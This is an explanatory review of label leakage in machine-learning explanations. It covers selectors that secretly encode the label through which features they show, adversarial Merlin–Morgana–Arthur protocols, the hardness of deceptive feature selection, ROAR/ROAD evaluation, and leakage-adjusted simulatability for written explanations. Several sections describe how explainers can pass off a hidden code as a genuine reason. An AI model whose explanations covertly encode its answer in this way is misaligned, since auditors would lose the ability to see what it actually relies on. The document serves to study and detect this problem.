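Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem small enough to calculate exactly the best a leak-free selector can do. It has ten fair bits in five pairs, and the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Each bit can be shown as 0, shown as 1 or hidden, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible explanations. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints, can then find the best probability for each.

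L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network that selects features internally, all achieved lower error than the best leak-free selector with the same number of features. The comparison used all 1,024 possible inputs, so the difference can't be due to chance in sampling, and all four must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, while perfect prediction without leakage takes 7.5 on average (1.5 for each of the five AND pairs). SUWR stayed close to the leak-free optimum and never beat it. The REAL-X result agrees with Puli and colleagues' finding that it encodes under a tight limit.

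The second experiment used the familiar synthetic data with a control-flow feature, this time with separate test cases. The table shows results for one of the three such datasets.

| Method | Shows control-flow feature | Irrelevant share of selections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
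| SUWR | 100% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

A predictor given exactly the right features reached 0.818, and one given all eleven reached only 0.558. SUWR had the highest AUROC of the five methods on this dataset and on the two other datasets with a control-flow feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues think that leaking selectors overfit, because a code learned on the training cases may not work on new ones. That would explain why leakage helped in the first experiment but not in this one.

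SUWR had some advantage because its maximum of five features matched the largest number that mattered in any case, while INVASE and REAL-X had to find the right number through the penalty alone. Only three features matter in half of the cases, so a selector that always revealed five and missed no relevant ones would have an irrelevant share of exactly 20%. The stopping rule therefore seems to have done little on this dataset. TabNet showed the control-flow feature almost every time here but still leaked in the first experiment, so doing well on this measure does not rule out leakage elsewhere.

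On images, SUWR beat both REAL-X and a method that uses the same fixed pixels for every image. On pictures of clothing, SUWR reached an accuracy with six patches of 3 × 3 pixels that the fixed method had not reached with ten. On handwritten digits, its advantage over fixed pixels became marginal beyond about thirty pixels. Choosing pixels separately for each image helped only modestly, but a selector that does not leak the label could not have matched L2X's 96% accuracy from one pixel.

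The order of the reveals can also be read as an account of the decision. In one image of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, which ruled out 8. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8.

SUWR runs its network again for every reveal, so inputs with many features take a lot of compute. Lyu (2025), in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, a doctoral thesis that includes the SUWR work, calls applying it directly to large language models impractical because it assumes structured features with independent representations. A language model's internal representation of a word depends on the surrounding words, so revealing one word's representation can leak information about the others. Lyu suggests exploring a weaker guarantee for text. SUWR also explains only its own predictions.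 Someone could train it to imitate another model's outputs, but the masks would still show what SUWR used.

### Filling the gaps with random values

In SUWR, the selector no longer has access to the whole input. Ellinson and colleagues keep full access for the selector and train it jointly with the predictor, but they change what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature.

They give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. Temperature therefore matters every day. But if the system replaces hidden features with zero, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and the predictor can learn that zero means warm. Temperature is then missing from the explanations for all warm days, much as troponin was in the chest-pain example.

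Ellinson and colleagues prove a general version. If a feature matters only through which of several ranges it falls in, some selector and predictor can hide it whenever it falls in its most common range and score better on the joint objective than an honest pair. For example, if 70% of days are warm, the explanations can omit temperature on those days with no loss of accuracy. Unlike Jethani and colleagues' lemma about decision trees, this result doesn't require different branches to use different features, and it covers features that affect the label directly.

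The 70% figure is a lower bound on the worst-case omission rate, and training may produce a lower rate. In the synthetic data, the two ranges are equally likely, so the bound is 50%. INVASE and L2X missed the control-flow feature at rates not far below that. In single runs on slightly correlated features, INVASE missed it in 94% of cases, so the rate can also exceed the bound.

Their method, Hide-and-Seek, has one network that assigns each feature j a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and a second network that predicts the label from

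z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

where x̂_j is the value of the same feature in a randomly drawn training case. A mask value of 1 passes the feature through unchanged, and 0 replaces it completely. For the final explanation, features with a mask value above 0.5 count as selected. Because the mask varies smoothly, ordinary gradients can train both networks at once. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to be brief.

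Random values remove the advantage of the café's trick. In a simpler case from Ellinson and colleagues, an ice cream seller makes sales only at 25°C or above. Suppose half of all days are that warm. If the selector hides the temperature on warm days, the predictor sees a cold reading that looks genuine on half of them. It can then be right at most 75% of the time, compared with 100% when zero stood for "warm", so the selector does better by showing the temperature every day.

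The results on control-flow features support this. In the median run on all three synthetic datasets, Hide-and-Seek found the control-flow feature every time. It also found 97% to 99% of all relevant features, and at most 4% of its selections were irrelevant. Training and explaining took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and almost 79 minutes for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues raised the correlation between every pair of features to as much as 0.9, Hide-and-Seek still found the control-flow feature in at least 99.4% of cases.

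The credit-card data were harder. In the three settings with a control-flow feature, Hide-and-Seek found 87%, 96% and 87% of the relevant features, more than REAL-X or INVASE, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. In the setting where INVASE had made no mistakes, Hide-and-Seek found 67% of the relevant features, and 26% of its selections were irrelevant.

### A code that survives random draws

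Ellinson and colleagues claim a theoretical guarantee against leakage only for an idealized version, in which each feature is either fully shown or fully replaced and the replacements are drawn from the conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the hidden features among cases with the same shown values. They argue that the filled-in input then has the same distribution as real data, so the predictor can't detect which features were replaced and leakage is impossible.

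The working method departs from this ideal by drawing each replacement separately, ignoring the other features, so an April bill of $50 may appear next to a May bill of $5,000. A predictor that has learned how bills usually change from month to month could detect the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues consider such mismatches much harder to exploit than a fixed zero, and their tests on correlated data support this view.

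The other departure is the use of fractional masks. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as hidden, but 40% of its value still reaches the predictor. If the feature follows a standard normal distribution, the blended value has the same sign as the original about 69% of the time, so an "unselected" control-flow feature could still influence the prediction.

Even the ideal version has a deeper problem. The argument treats the set of shown features as fixed, but the selector picks it after looking at the whole input, including the features it then hides. For example, an input might have two independent fair bits, where the label equals the first and the second is noise. The selector always hides the first bit and shows the second only when it equals the label. Otherwise, a fresh coin flip replaces the second bit. The value the predictor receives for the second bit then matches the label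 75% of the time. In half of all cases it matches because the selector showed a matching bit, and in another quarter because the coin flip happened to match.

Because the bits are independent, the draws in this example are exactly the conditional ones, and the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real data, with all four combinations equally likely. But without detecting which bits were replaced, the predictor can learn that the second bit goes with the label in the filled-in inputs, though not in real ones. With nine noise bits treated this way, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time, although none of the shown features has any bearing on the label. The guarantee therefore fails when the selector's choice can depend on features it then hides, which Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition forbids.

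Whether training would find such a code depends on what else the selector could show. Here, showing one feature, the first bit, is enough to determine the label. The code uses half a feature on average but improves the log-likelihood by only 0.13, so training would favor it only where real evidence is spread thinly over many features, as in an image. The low rate of irrelevant selections on the synthetic data suggests that Hide-and-Seek didn't use a code there. The higher rate on the credit-card data could come from correlated bills or from a code, and counting correct features can't distinguish the two.

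Ellinson and colleagues nearly raise this objection in an appendix. They try replacing hidden values with "knockoffs", synthetic copies designed to preserve the correlations between features, and acknowledge that the theory behind knockoffs doesn't hold here because the selector chooses the set from the data. They don't apply this point to their main guarantee. In their tests, knockoffs did no better than independent draws.

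*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that realistic replacements can also hide what a model relies on. Suppose a classifier recognizes ships only by the water around them. If the explanation shows the ship, a generative model trained on the same photographs will fill in the water, and the classifier will get the answer right, which makes the ship look like the reason. Independent random values can instead create a feature that the original image lacked. For example, a cat-shaped piece cut from a plain black image looks like a cat when surrounded by noise.

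### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues test the predictor against an adversary instead of filling in hidden features realistically. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in the theory of interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin and Morgana are selectors that send him features from the same input, Merlin to help him name the right class and Morgana to make him name a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the features, and he may answer "Don't know".

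Suppose photographs of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky. Under ordinary joint training, Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Morgana can break this code by sending sky from a photograph of a boat. Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send a piece of the boat, which Morgana can't find in a photograph of an island. The attacker that Liu and colleagues added to rationale training works on the same principle, but here Arthur can abstain and two measurements give a guarantee.

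Completeness is how often Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur trains on a weighted sum of two losses, one for each selector.

Morgana also discourages explanations that omit a control-flow feature. In the three-bit example without noise, if Merlin shows only the copied bit, Arthur has to accept "a = 1" and "b = 1" as signs that the label is 1. But when the label is 0, the uncopied bit is 1 half the time, and Morgana can send that bit. To stop her, Arthur has to insist on seeing c as well.

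Wäldchen and colleagues tested the idea on US census records with a classifier they deliberately trained to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature and was penalized for showing sex. Without Morgana, he switched to a code like the one based on height and hair colour, showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, he went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

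They had first removed marital status and "relationship" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. With those features included, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur the person's sex. Morgana can't prevent this, since "husband" does indicate a man. An adversary removes arbitrary signals but not genuine proxies. Similarly, EVAL-X catches a background pixel but accepts "masterpiece".

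### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features. To measure it, take an input, note the feature Merlin sends, and find all the inputs that contain that feature. Precision is the share of them that belong to the same class, averaged over inputs. Like EVAL-X, it measures what the feature predicts when nobody has chosen it for the occasion. With two equally common classes, a useless feature has a precision of 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for such classes

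precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s), where k = κ/α

Here ε_c is the rate at which Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana fools him, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Both are easy to measure on test data, but κ and α are not, and the guarantee depends heavily on them. If both error rates are 5%, the formula guarantees a precision of 90% when k is 1, about 60% when k is 10, and less than 50% once k exceeds about 15.

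The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how far features that are individually useless can still indicate the class as a group. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, where κ is 6, one class contains six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture of six different fish. The other contains six pictures that each show one of those fish and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit or fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%. Merlin and Arthur can still use any fruit to indicate the first class and any fish to indicate the second, which fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. Morgana can exploit this strategy only on those two, because one contains all the misleading fruits and the other all the misleading fish. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the same strategy would defeat the third player that Yu and colleagues added to rationale training.

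Nobody can yet calculate κ for realistic data. It is never larger than the number of features in a single input, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues instead assume that κ is small, and conjecture that Merlin would find even a large κ hard to exploit.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves a version of this conjecture. It represents inputs and features as networks and shows that finding the most deceptive choice of features that still passes given completeness and soundness tests is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. If a further conjecture holds, no efficient method can guarantee a result within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the worst deception, where m is the number of possible features.

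Wäldchen cautions that this doesn't yet rule out deception. Hardness results of this type concern the worst cases, and real data may be easier. The factor also grows slowly and is less than 6 for a million possible features, so the result still allows for a method that always finds a substantial fraction of the worst deception.

The other unknown, α, compares the two selectors. Among inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features, it measures how often Morgana can fool Arthur relative to how often Merlin convinces him. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound when he isn't. Wäldchen and colleagues have in mind an auditor who tests a company's hiring system with their own Morgana, who would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin. For the census records, which have 14 features with at most seven shown, she could try all 3,432 sets of seven, but she can't search photographs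 exhaustively.

The theory also assumes that each input fully determines its class. In the published training procedure, both selectors receive the input and its true class, which is harmless under that assumption. But when the outcome is uncertain, as with hospital readmission, a Merlin given the actual outcome could leave out "denies" and show "chest pain", as in Jethani and colleagues' example.

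Wäldchen and colleagues checked the guarantee directly on pairs of handwritten digits by searching the dataset for other images that contained the same pixels. One feature that Merlin chose for a four appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. With κ and α assumed to be modest constants, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as a lower bound should be. The two were close for large masks, but the guaranteed precision dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the shortest explanations, where encoding the label would help a selector most.

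## Attribution maps that reveal the class they explain

The selectors in the previous sections learn what to show by training with a predictor. Many explanations in practice come instead from attribution methods, which score each input feature by its influence on a trained model. Users then look at the highest-scoring features, often as a heat map. Most of these methods aren't trained with a predictor, so they can't develop a private code with one, but their explanations can still reveal the class they explain.

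### One map per class

Jethani and colleagues, in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class the user asks about. SHAP scores a feature by how much it raises the probability of that class, averaged over many subsets of the other features. LIME fits a weighted sum of the features to the class's probability on altered copies of the input. Grad-CAM, which works on image networks, uses the gradients of the class's score to weight the network's internal maps, then sets negative values to zero. All three rank evidence against the class last, so a user who looks only at the top 10% of features misses it.

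Suppose half of a hospital's patients return within 30 days, and one patient's discharge summary mentions heart failure and family support at home. Heart failure is four times as common among patients who return, and family support is three times as common among those who don't. Among patients with the same outcome, the two findings occur independently. Together they give odds of return of 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. A map for the class "returns" highlights heart failure, which by itself implies an 80% probability of return.

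Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician who, at the start of a shift, has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the patient's risk of death at 52%, but the highlighted passages may all point towards death. The clinician would then miss reassuring passages that could also affect the patient's care.

### Letting the true label choose the class

A researcher with a labelled test set can generate the attribution map for each case's true class, which inflates the fidelity score. The table gives average log-likelihoods for patients with both findings. The evaluator is of the EVAL-X type, so it predicts from the values it is shown and does not treat the choice of which values to show as evidence.

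| Features shown | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Both findings | −0.683 |
| The one that favours the true outcome | −0.251 |
| The one that favours the predicted outcome | −0.817 |

When the map is computed for the true label, it highlights heart failure for patients who returned and family support for those who didn't. The evaluator therefore receives only evidence for the right answer. Training on random subsets doesn't help, because the label has already influenced which evidence the evaluator receives.

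When the map explains the predicted label, it shows heart failure for all these patients. This makes the evaluator overconfident about those who don't return, and the score falls below that of the full input. Using the predicted class removes the false gain in the average score, but a person looking at one map still sees one-sided evidence.

### Keeping the whole distribution

The alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose is a distribution-aware method, which tries to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Ideally, its ranking of the features would minimize

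E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | top n% of x) ) ]

The average is over inputs x and values of n from 0 to 100. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with the second distribution when the first is correct. For the patient above, the loss from showing only heart failure is 0.134, the difference between −0.683 and −0.817. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's probabilities are correct, a ranking that minimizes this average gets the best possible score among methods that don't see the true label.

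Selecting the top n% is a discrete step, so gradients can't optimize this objective directly. SHAP-KL approximates it by computing SHAP scores from the divergence instead of from one class's probability. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce these scores in a single pass. Jethani and colleagues also count REAL-X as distribution-aware.

SHAP-KL doesn't always find the best ranking. If the discharge summary also includes an irrelevant room number, SHAP-KL gives heart failure a score of 0.054, the room number 0 and family support −0.044. The top two features then imply 80% again, although the objective would rank the two real findings first. Family support ranks below the room number because showing it alone moves the prediction to 25%, which is further from 57% than the 50% a reader would assume with no findings.

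### Results on three medical datasets

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on electrocardiograms (detecting a conduction fault in the heart), retinal photographs (grading diabetic eye disease on five levels) and discharge summaries (predicting readmission within 30 days). For each method, they plotted the evaluator's log-likelihood against the share of features shown, from 0 to 100%, and used the area under the curve as the score. The table shows eight of the methods. The class-dependent ones explain the predicted class. Scores closer to zero are better.

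| Method | Heart traces | Retinas | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distribution-aware* | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | failed to train |
| *Class-dependent* | | | |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
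| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the class-dependent counterparts of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, so comparing each pair shows the effect of changing the objective. Both KL versions did better than their counterparts on heart traces and retinas, and slightly worse on summaries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461. The advantage is less consistent across all the methods, since Grad-CAM nearly tied with REAL-X on heart traces.

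When the true label determined which class to explain, many class-dependent methods scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. This is the warning sign of label leakage, but on the retinal photographs estimation error also produced it. FastSHAP-KL doesn't use the label, so in theory a subset of the image can't score higher on average than the whole image, yet some of its subsets scored slightly higher. Jethani and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have learned to predict better from small subsets than from large ones, and they treat the excess as a rough measure of estimation error. The excess for the class-dependent methods was larger, so they conclude that leakage caused most of it.

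That inference is reasonable, but another source of error may have contributed. The retinal test set had equal numbers of all five grades, while 73.5% of the full collection was normal. An evaluator trained on the original mix would give poorly calibrated probabilities on the balanced set, and the theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Jethani and colleagues checked that the evaluator matched the original model on full images, but compared AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

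Class-dependent maps remain useful when the class is the same for every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of various molecules make them likely to stop a bacterium from growing. A distribution-aware objective does not prevent encoding either, since REAL-X encodes when it is allowed to show only one feature.

Some maps also depend on the class less than their formulas suggest. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in maps for a model's two most likely classes. On three of four ImageNet networks, they found no evidence that Grad-CAM's typical overlap was below half. On the fourth, the result depended on which layer they used. Maps that barely change with the class can leak little about it, but users also can't learn from them why the model preferred one class to the other.

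### The shape of the missing region

ROAR, the test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new model on what is left, can leak the label through the location of the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new model can still predict every label correctly from which side is blank, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

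The reverse test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, can rate a useless map highly. If a map makes the test remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, the retrained model can predict the class from where the blank area is and score perfectly.

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after removal and filling. Then

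I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits the accuracy of a retrained model. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit limits the best possible accuracy to between 75% and 89%. On the right, the first term is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

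In the left–right task, the mask carries one bit about the class, and the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known. If a uniform grey patch replaces the object, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hides the removal completely, the third term is one bit, so the total is zero and the new model can only guess.

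Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 masks without any of the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A classifier that saw the full images reached about 85%. A second network could identify the filled-in pixels almost perfectly when they all had the same colour. Nobody had trained the attribution method to signal anything, but a mask may reveal the class by tracing the outline of an object, such as a horse. That is reasonable for an explanation, but it undermines a test that is supposed to have removed the object.

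### ROAD

Their remedy, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together, then adds a little noise so that a model can't recognize the pattern. A generative network hid the removals better, but it took more computation to train and sometimes invented features, such as new markings on a dog.

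Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Uniform fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
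| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the most important pixels were removed first, the version of integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image went from worst to best of the four. Retraining now made little difference, so ROAD omits it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

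The results were weaker on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of dishes. The neighbour fill raised the correlation between the two removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' scores were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking, and that the two orders may measure different abilities. Even so, the large gain in consistency on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every dataset.

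### Later tests of ROAR and ROAD

Later researchers agree that masks leak the class but propose different remedies. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the model on randomly masked inputs, much as EVAL-X is trained. They then remove a random part of the explanation, never more than the fine-tuning masks removed. To test the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer, producing versions with a known order from best to worst. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier scores did.

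ROAD remains in use as a check against leakage through the shape of the removed pixels, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). But Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that it still rewards certain shapes. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

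Blurring probably helps because it produces compact masks, which remove more information from an image than scattered masks of the same area. On bird photographs, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. This bias toward compact masks doesn't depend on class information in the mask, so hiding the mask doesn't remove it.

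*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a way that class-dependent maps leak the label through the pixels that remain. For example, stripes may be typical of zebras but also appear on some cats. They count towards "zebra" and against "cat", so ROAR removes them from the zebra photographs and leaves them on the cats. In the altered data, stripes appear only in cat photographs, and the new model can learn to associate them with "cat" even if the map was correct.

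Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features instead, and retraining only the model's final layer. They also object to how ROAD fills in removed features, because many attribution methods measure a feature's importance against a particular blank value, and a test that uses a different fill no longer matches the explanation. However, a fixed blank value leaves the mask visible, and Rong and colleagues' top-or-bottom map gets a perfect score when the top features are kept. Freezing the earlier layers probably makes it harder for the model to learn to read the class from the mask, but Cai and colleagues don't test this.

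The choice of filling can favour a class. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested three fillings on 1,100 sound clips and three kinds of network. Each filling produced its own pattern of class scores even when it replaced the entire clip, so none was neutral.

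## Leakage-adjusted simulatability for written explanations

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X need a mask, which a written explanation doesn't have. Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which controls for leakage without a mask.

Earlier work mostly scored written explanations by their similarity to human ones, often with BLEU, which measures shared phrases. If the correct answer is A but the model picks B, an explanation supporting A can score higher because it resembles the human one more closely, even though it can't be the model's reason for picking B. Hase and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the model's own output, so they began with simulatability.

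### Where a correct guess comes from

A simulator that sees an input and an explanation can predict the model's output for several reasons. The input may be so easy that the explanation makes no difference. The explanation may state the output, so the simulator can copy it. Or the explanation's content may provide information that, combined with the input, points to the output. Hase and colleagues want to credit an explanation only for its content.

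They remove the effect of easy inputs by subtraction. For each case i,

gain_i = c_i(x, e) − c_i(x)

Here x is the input, e is the explanation, and c_i is 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the information it is given and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is 1 when the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 when it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 when it doesn't change whether the prediction is right.

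To deal with stated outputs, they hide the input and have the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the case counts as leaking. They then compute

LAS₁ = average gain over the leaking cases

LAS₀ = average gain over the non-leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₁ + LAS₀) / 2

Both groups get the same weight, whatever their size, because the leaking group is usually much larger and would otherwise dominate the average.

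An invented example with 100 cases shows how much this can change a result.

| Group | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 70 | 88 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 4 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 76 | 92 | +16 points |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 16 points, but LAS is 0 because the gain in the leaking group cancels the loss in the non-leaking group. With the explanations, one more correct answer among the ten non-leaking cases would have raised LAS to 5, while one more in the leaking group would have raised it to only 0.6.

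### The simulator

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, as the simulator. For each explainer, they trained a separate copy to predict the task model's outputs using that explainer's explanations. They hid the input or the explanation in some of the training cases so that one simulator could make all the predictions the formula needs. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did worse than an ordinary model when it had only the input.

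They tested LAS on two datasets, CommonsenseQA (CQA) and SNLI. CQA consists of multiple-choice questions, and its human explanations come from CoS-E. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Its human explanations come from e-SNLI.

For CQA, the tuned training mix contained no cases with the question hidden. The leakage test on CQA therefore gives the simulator a kind of input that was absent from its training, and the test may miss some leaks. Both datasets offer three answers, so a simulator that guesses will be right about a third of the time, and the test will wrongly count about a third of the explanations that reveal nothing as leaking.

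Using only two groups, leaking and non-leaking, seems to affect LAS less. Hase and colleagues also estimated each explanation's probability of leaking and sorted the cases by it into as many as 100 groups, which typically changed LAS by less than a point.

### Human and generated explanations

The leakage rates quoted earlier for human explanations, about 85% on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI, come from this test. At those rates, only about 140 of the 950 CQA questions and about 300 of the 9,824 SNLI pairs in the evaluation fall in the non-leaking group, yet that group counts for half of each score.

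Hase and colleagues compared the human explanations with those of four T5-based explainers. A reasoning explainer (RE) writes its explanation from the input alone, while a rationalizing explainer (RA) also receives the answer it has to explain. Each type has a multi-task version (MT), in which one model learns to answer and explain, and a serial-task version (ST), in which one model writes explanations and a second takes them as input before answering. In ST-RA, the first model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and the second chooses among the answers.

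The table gives the simulator's accuracy with both input and explanation, and LAS with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CQA accuracy | CQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| MT-RE | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| MT-RA | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| ST-RE | 93.87% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
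| ST-RA | 99.84% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

On SNLI, MT-RA's simulator accuracy is almost perfect, because its explanations let the simulator predict all but about three of the 9,824 outputs. Its LAS is 4.34, about the same as for human explanations, but the interval is wide, from 0.2 to 8.5. Intervals widen when very few explanations are in the non-leaking group.

The adjustment has a clearer effect on CQA. MT-RA's explanations again gave the highest simulator accuracy, slightly above the human explanations, but their LAS was −1.31, compared with 14.73 for the human explanations. ST-RA came closest to the human score on CQA and matched it on SNLI. Hase and colleagues conclude that ST-RA performs at roughly human level, but only in the sense that its explanations affect the simulator about as much as human explanations do.

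MT-RE did badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The test makes this more likely because it counts a case as non-leaking whenever the simulator answers wrongly from the explanation alone. The non-leaking group therefore includes misleading explanations as well as those that don't give away the answer. For example, one CQA question asked when people buy more products, and the answer was an economic boom. One person's whole explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The case counted as non-leaking, with a gain of −1.

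The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, since they account only for the choice of test cases. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, MT-RE's score on SNLI rose from −15.83 to −5.55 with one seed and −4.66 with the other, both far outside the published interval of ±1.81. MT-RA's score on CQA ranged from −1.31 to 6.33. The ranking of the explainers mostly stayed the same.

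Changing the simulator also had a large effect. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another language model, lowered the LAS of the human explanations on SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval of ±2.69. The explanations and labels were the same, so whether human explanations help on SNLI depends on which model is used as the simulator.

### Checks with people

Three of the researchers checked the simulator by doing the same task themselves on 600 cases. For each case, one person saw only the input, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both, for a total of 1,800 responses.

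Human leakage judgments correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, and the two agreed in 78% of cases. Hase and colleagues note that most disagreements were leaks that the simulator had missed. People could name the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator judged non-leaking. But guessing among three answers would have been right for about 71, so the simulator may have missed fewer than 87 real leaks.

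People and the simulator agreed less on the gain, with a correlation of 0.29. When the simulator gained from an explanation, people gained from it only 31% of the time. Usually it made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the output from the input. LAS therefore measures how much an explanation helps a model of T5's ability, and a person may need much less help. Because the people had no training on the explanations, their agreement with the simulator on leakage is useful evidence about plainly stated answers, but they couldn't have detected a code that the simulator had learned.

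In a second check, crowd workers rated the explanations for 200 cases from each dataset on a five-point scale, without knowing which explainer had written them. A quality filter left 902 responses. Ratings were not clearly related to the gain from the explanation. In a regression on the simulator's predictions, leakage was the strongest predictor of a good rating on both datasets.

Explanations that leaked were rated only slightly higher, averaging 2.58 on CQA, compared with 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 3.02. The difference in average rating was larger between cases the simulator got right with both input and explanation and cases it got wrong (0.26 on CQA and 0.37 on SNLI), so leakage ranks first only in the regression. The instructions may have contributed to the higher ratings for leaking explanations, since they told workers to judge how well an explanation supported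 the answer, and an explanation that repeats the answer can easily seem supportive. Still, a developer who trained explanations to please such raters would have some incentive to make them leak.

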